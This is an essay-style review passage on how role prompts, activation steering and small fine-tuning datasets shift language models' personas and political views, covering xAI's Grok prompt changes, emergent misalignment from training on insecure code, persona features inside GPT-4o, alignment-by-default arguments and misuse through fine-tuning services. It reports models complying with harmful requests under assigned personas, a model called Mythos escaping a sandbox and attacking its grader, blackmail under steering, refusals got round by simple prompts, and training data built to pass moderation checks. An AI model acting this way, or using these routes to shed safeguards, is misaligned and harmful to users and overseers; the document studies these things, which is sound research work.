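Steering experiments show that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and then asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a large language model. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. So an ordinary role prompt can change what a model talks about without replacing its Assistant persona. More aggressive prompts can have a larger effect. Prompts that assigned personas designed to comply with harmful requests got harmful answers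 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of request without a persona.

Models can also move along the axis when nobody asks them to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like ones and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The researchers conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

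Little of this drift appears to carry over from one reply to the next. The content of the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the model's next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). If position depends mainly on the latest message, a coding question in the middle of an emotional conversation should bring the model most of the way back. Changing the topic halfway through a conversation would test this directly.

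The axis measures how closely a model resembles the Assistant, not its political opinions, and a model can flatter a conservative or a progressive while still closely resembling the Assistant. Timoneda's experiment comes closer to testing whether a shift in stated political views persists when the topic changes. After discussing abortion, users asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned. The systems could infer a user's general ideology from the conversation, but only Grok also accommodated it on the new topic.

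### The Grok episode

Grok is the best-known case of an owner using prompts to change a model's politics. After xAI launched it in November 2023, Elon Musk, who owns the company, and his supporters often found its answers too "woke", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok had also named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates.

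Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. In one answer that users then shared, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

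On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI took Grok offline for a time.

In the explanation that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to lines other than the one about political incorrectness. The company ran ablations, changing parts of the instructions to find out which ones produced the behaviour. One of the lines it identified described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever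 leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

If xAI's explanation is right, the prompt mostly made Grok defer to the people it was talking to, some of whom were trolls. That explanation is convenient for xAI, because a few bad lines are easier to fix than bad training. Experts whom Czopek consulted thought that training on posts from X had probably contributed. Removing lines from the prompt can show that some of them were needed to trigger the behaviour in Grok, but another model might have ignored them. Still, Grok isn't the only model that responds to such lines. When Debevc and colleagues told open models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", agreement with the racial-superiority item rose by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale, though the researchers treat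 that result as exploratory.

xAI kept revising the instructions. On July 11 it told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok 4, released on July 9, had a different problem, which was that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, xAI responded with another line, requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis". The Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also allowed the model to ignore users who demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question.

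The New York Times tried to measure how system prompts affected Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under a July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

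By July 11, over half of Grok's answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times summary that FlowingData quotes. The Times took this as a sign that Musk's control was limited. With only 41 questions, some of the movement could be noise, but a third is a large share to move against the owner's wishes. The reporters also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without the public prompt, and its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The public version's slant therefore seems to have come mainly from the prompt.

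### Later versions of Grok

xAI continued to market Grok as the alternative to liberal chatbots. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes the promotion of Grok 4.20 in those terms. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones.

In a Washington Post test in June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33 percent and a balanced answer in 27 percent, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. It was the most right-leaning of the six models tested, but still leaned slightly left. On trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matches Musk's public position and suggests a deliberate intervention, according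 to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3 percent.

By October 2026, the research studio Convovo had asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate and not hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97 percent. Grok chose the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

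Much of this may come from what Grok found online before answering. It retrieved a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of its answers and posts from X for 41 percent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, and that the researchers also found extra hidden instructions in some of its requests. Retrieved pages are part of the context, so a one-line question can turn into a long prompt that the user never sees.

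The study used the developer interface. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps refused to recommend anyone, but that simple prompts got round the refusal and produced recommendations that largely matched those from the developer interface.

### What a thin prompt leaves to the default

Claim 3 is false as worded, because short prompts often change a model's stated answers, sometimes on most of a questionnaire. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that a prompt with little detail changes the answers it plainly bears on, while the model's default views fill in much of what the prompt leaves open. This would explain why Gemma's centrist persona kept left-libertarian opinions and why its authoritarian leftist persona believed in rehabilitation. It may also explain why a prompt about distrusting the media moved Grok to the right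 on economics but not on abortion.

Larger models inferred more from the same label and made better use of long descriptions, so some of what looks like a persistent default may just be small models failing to work out what an assigned view implies. The largest model in either persona study has 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models are much more capable. They may be able to infer a bishop's view on the death penalty from the word "bishop" alone.

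Debevc and colleagues also had their models detect hate speech under the same political personas. The assigned ideology had only a modest effect on the models' judgments, even though it had moved their questionnaire scores by several points. The personas may have been shallow. But people with different politics often agree on whether a post is hateful, so even a faithful persona might not change the judgments much.

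A better test would compare a prompted model with real people who hold the assigned view, on questions where those people differ from both the model's default and the stereotype of their group. Catholic bishops on the death penalty and pro-union Republicans are two examples. After twenty messages about something else, the researcher would ask a new set of questions.

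## How fine-tuning changes a model's values

Fine-tuning could in principle replace a model's default views on every topic at once, including topics a prompt doesn't address. Claim 4 was that it can do this with few resources. The evidence mostly supports the claim, but it also shows that the change often spreads far beyond the subject of the training examples, sometimes in unwanted ways.

### How little data it takes

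An early example was RightWingGPT, a GPT model fine-tuned to give right-leaning answers to political questions. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, put the computing cost at $300. Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?* describes how a New Zealand researcher used political texts to make chatbots that consistently scored left, right or centre on political tests.

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also changes a model's answers on other topics. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 instructions on six topics, including guns, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 answers at a time, all from one topic and one side, after removing instructions that touched on the other topics. A model's score on a topic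 was its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones, so scores ran from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

Both models leaned left before fine-tuning. Training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science as well. Some of its shifts on economics were nearly 2 points, the full width of the scale. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the results, so it might have been detecting its own partisan style. But the models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass Test, whose questions people wrote.

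Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on smaller amounts of data, all about gender and sexuality. A hundred left-leaning or right-leaning examples were enough to move its answers on economics and race. On immigration, where the model started out roughly neutral, 100 left-leaning examples moved it to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning ones hardly moved it. We would expect this if the model had a stronger prior toward the left on immigration, but right-leaning examples did move its answers on the other two topics. The training still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan examples into the 52,000 ordinary ones in Alpaca.

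In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three small models to take specific positions on a range from progressive left to conservative right, rather than just left or right. Fine-tuning moved the models toward the intended positions, and adding explicit prompts improved the match only slightly.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's political views even when the training examples don't look partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on datasets of 50 to 200 examples that contained no slurs or conspiracy theories and passed moderation checks. Two of the datasets contained answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, one set leaning right and the other left. Each set moved the model in the direction it leaned on most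 other political topics, such as criminal justice and the environment. The model's answers about food and holidays also shifted. Its answers to questions with no obvious ideological content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and its accuracy on school mathematics stayed within a percentage point of the original.

Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never expressed extreme views in its answers, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did 28 percent of the time. Another model, trained on 100 exchanges about music in the voice of a conservative country fan, did so 51 percent of the time.

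The researchers compared fine-tuning on 200 examples with a prompt containing five of them. The prompt moved answers in the same direction, but by much less. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens associations the model already has. But the prompt used far fewer examples, and one with all 200 might have had an effect closer to that of fine-tuning.

Ideology may not explain all of the extremity. On prompts that invited extreme views, the right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 for hard-right content, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 for hard-left content. Modest fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards against harmful requests, and similar damage could explain some of this rise.

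### When the content of the training seems not to matter

Kamal and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict these studies. They fine-tuned each of four models on four kinds of task, such as summarization and classification, once with a politically neutral dataset and once with one that had strong political connotations. They then compared each fine-tuned model's two Political Compass scores with the original model's. Adding up their results gives significant shifts in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and 24 of 32 after political training.

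If technical text changes a model's score on a political questionnaire as often as political text does, the questionnaire may be measuring something else, such as how the model responds to the answer format. Kamal and colleagues take this view, and it is a serious problem for studies that compare a model only with its earlier self. But counting significant shifts ignores their size and direction. There is also no reason to expect political text to push a model one way if the text doesn't take a side.

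In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on 98 examples of supporting teams from coastal states and another on 99 examples of supporting Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but both copies' political answers changed a good deal and in much the same way. For example, both supported the Second Amendment more than the original model did.

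Both copies also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original nearly always gave 9. When asked to explain a score of 1, the Southern model once replied that it should have been a 9. Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may simply have learned to state opinions, since every training example stated one.

A better test is therefore to fine-tune models on two datasets with the same format and opposite content. If the models move in opposite directions on topics outside the training, the content must matter. Chen and colleagues' and Graham and colleagues' datasets mostly pass this test, and Terry's don't. Kamal and colleagues compared neutral text with political text and didn't run this test. So fine-tuning can carry a political position from one topic to others, but a changed questionnaire score isn't enough to show that it has.

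### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones, even when the training data doesn't involve political opinions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a contract killing to a user who was tired of their husband.

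The researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time and the original GPT-4o never did. They call this emergent misalignment. Control datasets helped them find out which feature of the examples produced it:

| Training examples | Effect on unrelated questions |
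|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | About 20 percent misaligned answers |
| Secure code | No comparable misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No comparable misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | More compliance, but no comparable misalignment |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, mainly to questions in the training format |
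| Number sequences written by an ordinary or helpful model | Little or no misalignment |

The comparison with insecure code that the user requested is the most informative, because the code is the same and only the apparent intent differs. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but a teacher could write the same flaw for a security class without malice. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent drives the effect.

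The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards. The model trained to comply with such requests, by contrast, didn't express malice unprompted elsewhere. The number sequences contained no harmful instructions, though they included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues report a rate of about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original experiments found a rate of 20 percent on the eight selected questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Asking for answers formatted as code raises the rate.

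The effect of intent is also less reliable than the GPT-4o results suggest. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen 2.5 14B, training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and training on the same code framed as educational produced 4.5 to 8 percent. These rates are low and the model is fairly small, but the difference is the opposite of the one found in GPT-4o.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to test whether the effect depends on post-training. The fine-tuned model answered everything with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application that the model had to complete. Training on insecure code produced many more misaligned answers than training on secure code, and more than the same training produced in the post-trained version. They advise caution about the exact rates, because an answer in this format can be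 both insecure code and a malicious statement. Still, a model can generalize from insecure code to other bad behaviour without having learned a developer's idea of good behaviour.

### The characters behind the change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects produced broad misalignment, just as insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and carries much less information about how a malicious character talks than an example answer does, so the model must already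 have had most of what it needed to behave like one.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

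Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation much like the persona selection model. Training rewards the model for making the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, and strengthening a bad character from the pretraining text does this. But the same character also recommends crimes and wants to rule the world.

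OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examines the features whose activity fell most during the bad-advice training. Several of them respond to advice, explanations, and answers in question-and-answer text. The one that fell most is most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring its activity brought misaligned answers below 1 percent in every misaligned model, without making the models incoherent.

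But removing such features from the original model mostly didn't make it malicious. Losing the helpful assistant therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment, which also requires another character to take the assistant's place.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where that character comes from. They repeated the feature analysis on four open-weight models and searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text associated with the features that mattered. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This connects the behaviour to ordinary human writing, but it doesn't show that a model pretrained without villains would be immune. Extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI didn't protect Tice and colleagues' models.

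Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the bad training begins. He ran the same responses through an unmodified Qwen model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, so the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and Nadaf identified a small set of directions they shared.

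Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. However, the model without these directions also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it is less surprising that misalignment did not spread beyond that behaviour.

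*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages a model's ability to represent characters at all. It reports that models trained on insecure code gave answers bunched near the top of the rating scale, quite unlike the original models' answers when they played toxic characters. This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only swaps one intact character for another. But damage alone doesn't easily explain the steering results, so both processes may occur, perhaps in different proportions in different models.

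### Why the broad lesson is easier than the narrow one

Graham and colleagues cite work finding that a model trained on insecure code can more easily become malicious in general than learn only to write insecure code. A plausible explanation starts with the training set, which contains only coding requests, so a model that is malicious in general predicts the examples as well as one that is malicious only about code. If the model already has an internal direction that makes bad behaviour more likely everywhere, using it takes a smaller change than building a new rule that applies only to programs.

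Adjusting the training schedule doesn't seem to help much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports results for 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain, and none improved broad alignment without fitting the training data less well.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact relationship. They trained five models on bad medical advice or bad advice about extreme sports, varied the training settings, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on the trained topic (*p*ᵢₙ) and on an untrained one (*p*ₒᵤₜ). For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a line:

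Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. The slope β determines how strongly the behaviour spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that is unsafe on 50 percent of medical questions would then be unsafe on about 16 percent of questions about home repairs. If it were unsafe on 84 percent of medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be about 31 percent, and if it were unsafe on 98 percent, the figure would be about 50 percent.

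Changing the learning rate, training time and several other settings mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread by making the model learn less of what it was being taught. But training only some of the layers changed the slope. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A model can therefore learn narrow misbehaviour with less spread, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't tend to produce that result.

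When Mukherjee and colleagues used four of the models to predict the fifth, the line fit sycophancy much better than unsafe advice (median R² of 0.94 versus 0.67). Sycophancy also spread to untrained topics, appearing there at about the same rate as on the trained one, regardless of which part of the network was trained.

### Good behaviour spreads too

If training on bad advice can make a model bad in general, training on good advice might make it good in general. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a version of Mistral 7B trained to be helpful but without safety training. This version gave unsafe answers to more than 90 percent of a standard set of harmful requests.

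The researchers wrote four short constitutions. Three were based on different ways of judging actions: by their consequences, by duties and rules, and by the virtues they express. The fourth described an agent subordinate to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticize and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the rewritten answers became training examples. Each narrow version of the model was trained on 500 examples about either harassment or illegal activity, along with 500 ordinary helpful ones.

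Every narrow model became much safer in general, including on categories that the researchers had removed from its training data. Even the weakest gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than before. This isn't very surprising by itself, since a model that has learned to refuse help with harassment may refuse help with weapons out of the same habit.

On 360 statements about ethics, models trained on consequentialist answers became more utilitarian and those trained on duty-based answers became less so, although the training had covered only one kind of harm. The subordinate agent's views showed less clearly. These differences suggest that the examples did more than activate a generic good assistant, which should have produced much the same character under all four constitutions. However, the rewritten answers may have used each theory's vocabulary, which would make it easier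 for a model to learn to agree with similarly worded statements than to learn an ethical outlook.

Training on harmless data can also generalize in unwelcome ways. In *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a small Qwen model was trained on truthful arguments about benign topics. It then argued for conspiracy theories to a doubtful user 59 percent of the time, up from 23 percent, without any instruction to persuade. It often took one side of a claim, where before it had usually acknowledged several.

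Every training example paired a claim with an argument, so the model may just have learned to argue, without any change in its values. But the training still displaced the norm of presenting several sides, even on subjects the examples never mentioned.

### Is the default shallow, or are values bundled together?

These results could mean that the mainstream default is shallow, since a few hundred examples can displace it. They could also mean that a model's values are closely linked, since changing one changes the others.

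If a model's default views were shallow and separate from one another, a few examples about economics should change its views on economics and leave its views on policing alone. An unusual combination of views should also be about as easy to teach as a familiar one. If values are bundled, training on one topic should shift the model's views on others in a predictable pattern, and combinations that are rare among the people in the training text should take more examples to teach.

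The spread is evidence that values come in bundles, and the pattern suggests that these bundles correspond to kinds of people as much as to positions on a left–right scale. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music, it moved right overall but left on the environment. They suggest that such a person, perhaps a music professor, doesn't fit neatly into right-wing politics.

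Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, mapped such connections more systematically. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy, and measured how each copy's choices changed on all 66. They calculated the spread to each value from the share of test scenarios in which the model acted on it, *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards. The spread was (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the share rose and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it fell. A score of 0.5 therefore means that training on one value closed half the remaining gap to always acting on another.

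The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the activations the models produced when applying the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with a ceiling of about 0.89 for any symmetric measure. So the values are connected, but someone reading a list of them would not guess most of the connections. Liu and colleagues mention work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

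The activation-based similarities also correlated across models from different developers, at 0.84 on average. We would expect this if the bundles come mostly from pretraining on much the same text, though similar architectures or shared post-training data could contribute.

The two interpretations are compatible, because one concerns how much data a change takes and the other concerns how far it spreads. Bundling may explain why so little data is enough. If a model has already learned to imitate how a free-market economist or a malicious programmer thinks, fine-tuning needs only enough examples to make it start writing as that person, not separate examples for every subject.

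This makes fine-tuning less convenient for someone with unusual views than the small datasets suggest. If the diocese trained its chatbot only on answers opposing abortion, the model might come to defend the death penalty too. The diocese would probably need to include examples on each subject where Catholic teaching departs from the conservative stereotype. Paschalides and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn finer-grained positions, but a direct test would compare how many examples a model needs to learn the Catholic combination with how many it needs to learn the stereotyped one.

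### What the quick recovery shows

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples lowered the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar number of correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to the original training, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

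Returning the model to its default took about one fiftieth as many examples as were used to move it away, but this doesn't establish that the default is an attractor. The 6,000 examples used to move it away were the full dataset, not the smallest number that would have worked. Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 far from its default with 50 to 200 examples, about as many as Wang and colleagues needed to return their model to its default. A fair comparison would find the minimum in both directions with the same model and training settings.

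The recovery data wasn't neutral, either. Secure code is the opposite of insecure code, and correct health advice is what a helpful assistant would write. In the example with the assistant and the columnist, the assistant is more likely than the columnist to give each of these answers, so each one is evidence for the assistant. If the broad misbehaviour came from a change of character, we would expect a short series of these answers to reverse it, whether or not the default had any pull of its own.

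When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on benign text written by people, the model became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent within 5 to 10 steps. A strong pull toward mainstream values should have prevented this or reversed it as training continued, although the incoherence makes the result hard to interpret.

After 180 steps, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not fully returned to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Huang and colleagues found a similar trace of earlier training in models whose behaviour looked fully restored.

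OpenAI recovered the helpful assistant by restoring a single feature, without changing any weights, which shows that bad training leaves it largely intact. But the malicious character is also persistent. Nadaf tried three ways of editing it out of a misaligned model's weights, and none removed the tendency. Both characters seem to remain available in the same network, and fairly small amounts of training can switch the model between them. This fits the view that models move easily in both directions better than the view that they are pulled toward one character.

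None of these studies took an emergently misaligned model and trained it further on neutral material. Simple arithmetic might work, if the answers contained no explanations and the numbers had no unpleasant associations.

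## The argument that the default protects against misuse

A few hundred training examples can displace a model's default views, so claim 5, that the default protects people against misuse, depends on who can fine-tune a model and what they want from it. Misuse, in which a model does harm because somebody wants it to, differs from an accident, in which it does harm that nobody asked for, for example because training gave it aims its developer never intended. A tendency toward ordinary human values could prevent many accidents and still do little against misuse, because someone who wants the harm may be able to train the tendency away.

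### Alignment by default

Some researchers think that pretraining on human text already makes accidents less likely, a view known as alignment by default. *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, defends this view by comparing language models with the AI that earlier writers expected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and his best-known illustration is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The essay accepts the thesis in the abstract but argues that it is misleading about language models, because developers trained them to predict human writing rather than giving a powerful optimizer a goal.

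According to the essay, a model can't predict human writing well without learning its norms. It must learn that a threat differs from a request, that an accusation calls for a response, and that someone who makes an excuse admits there was a standard to meet. The essay suggests that these thin norms shade into fuller ideas of fairness, honesty and harm. Pretraining would then give a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Post-training selects from this prior instead of creating values from scratch, so we should expect a language model to be partly aligned by default.

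The essay cites a study that compared how well base and post-trained models predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In repeated games, where people reciprocate and retaliate, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better in one-shot games. This is decent evidence that pretraining teaches models how people behave, but people also cheat and take revenge, so it is not much evidence that the behaviour is good.

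The essay's account of bad behaviour is more contentious. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of the exploit on public websites. Mythos also attacked the model grading its work after that model rejected a submission. The essay attributes this behaviour to human-like reactions to pressure rather than to an alien goal. It cites Anthropic's finding that strengthening a pattern of activity associated with desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to commit blackmail in a test. Anthropic traced such patterns to pretraining. On this view, models inherit the full moral range of the people who wrote their training text.

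Almost any behaviour then fits the theory, since people have done nearly everything. The essay says the theory would be refuted if base models showed no tendency toward human behaviour however the prompt was framed, or if developers could align a system trained without any human data just as easily. But a pessimist would also expect neither result, because both concern only whether human text helps at all. Familiar failings are probably easier to anticipate than alien ones, though a very capable system that panics like a desperate employee could still do a great deal of damage. The essay calls the prior weak and doesn't rule out catastrophe.

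The essay also raises a deeper objection: a system that can simulate any human character isn't bound by the values of any of them, just as an actor who plays saints and villains equally well isn't necessarily a saint. It answers that such a system has at least learned what post-training needs in order to work. That seems right, but much still depends on whoever does the post-training.

### Asking models whether they want to change

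*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* describes an attempt to test whether models prefer to stay aligned. Its author asked 22 models from five companies to rate how much they would want to be modified to have more or less of each of 173 traits, from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly want"). The author also rated each trait's alignment, from −2 for "deceptive" to +2 for "honest", and correlated these ratings with the models' answers.

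The correlation was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.73 for GPT-5-Mini, but only 0.04 for Grok 4.1. Part of this reflects how pleasant the words sound. With that held constant, the correlation fell to 0.52 for the first two models and to −0.29 for Grok 4.1. Every model still opposed about 25 clearly harmful changes, such as becoming more deceptive. The author argues that a real attractor would have pulled models from all five companies toward similar preferences, and concludes that alignment is a target developers aim at, not a state models would reach by themselves.

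The ratings are open to dispute because they count "obedient" and "submissive" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a model that wanted to be honest and independent would lose points. Models' stated wishes may also have little to do with how they behave. GPT-4o opposed becoming more sycophantic, yet it was the model users most often criticized for sycophancy. The study also didn't test for an attractor, which would require retraining a model and seeing whether it went back. The results do show that companies training on much the same human text can produce models with very different stated preferences. This is a problem for the view that pretraining determines a model's preferences, but less so for the essay, which claims only a weak prior.

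The Cosmos Institute concedes in its essay that a bad actor can still weaponize a model with a good normative prior, and that fine-tuning can strip away post-training with surprisingly little data. It calls adversarial use a serious but separate problem. Anyone who thinks the default protects against misuse therefore needs another argument.

### Four premises and four actors

The most plausible version has four premises:

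1. Most people who would misuse a model can only write prompts.
2. By default, the model declines harmful requests or gives a moderate answer.
3. Changing the default requires the model's weights or a fine-tuning service.
4. People will notice a changed model, because its values shift together.

If all four premises were true, most people who tried to misuse a model would fail, and the rest would reveal themselves. How well the premises hold depends on who is attempting the misuse.

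An ordinary user can only write prompts, so the default protects against misuse by that user only if it withstands prompting. It resists blunt requests fairly well but skilful ones badly. When Lu and colleagues used prompts to assign models a compliant persona, the models gave harmful answers most of the time, though newer models may resist better.

Users can often misuse a model for political ends without tricking it. Writing a one-sided speech is a normal task for an assistant, and a user can ask for fifty versions and post them under fifty names. The people who read them never learn how the model would have answered their own questions. The default view mainly protects people who ask the model directly, and does much less for those who read what someone else had it write.

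A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights but doesn't have a copy of them, so the provider can inspect the training examples, test the finished model and close the account. Inspecting the examples isn't enough, since the datasets that Graham and colleagues used passed moderation checks. Testing the model is more promising. When they asked the model trained on right-leaning economics about Black people, its answer attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, not continuing discrimination. Some models trained on left-leaning material gave answers that were open to political violence. A provider who asked such questions could well catch the change, but one who tested only mathematics and small talk would find almost nothing wrong. The customer can also collect a closed model's answers and use them to train a different model that the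 provider doesn't control.

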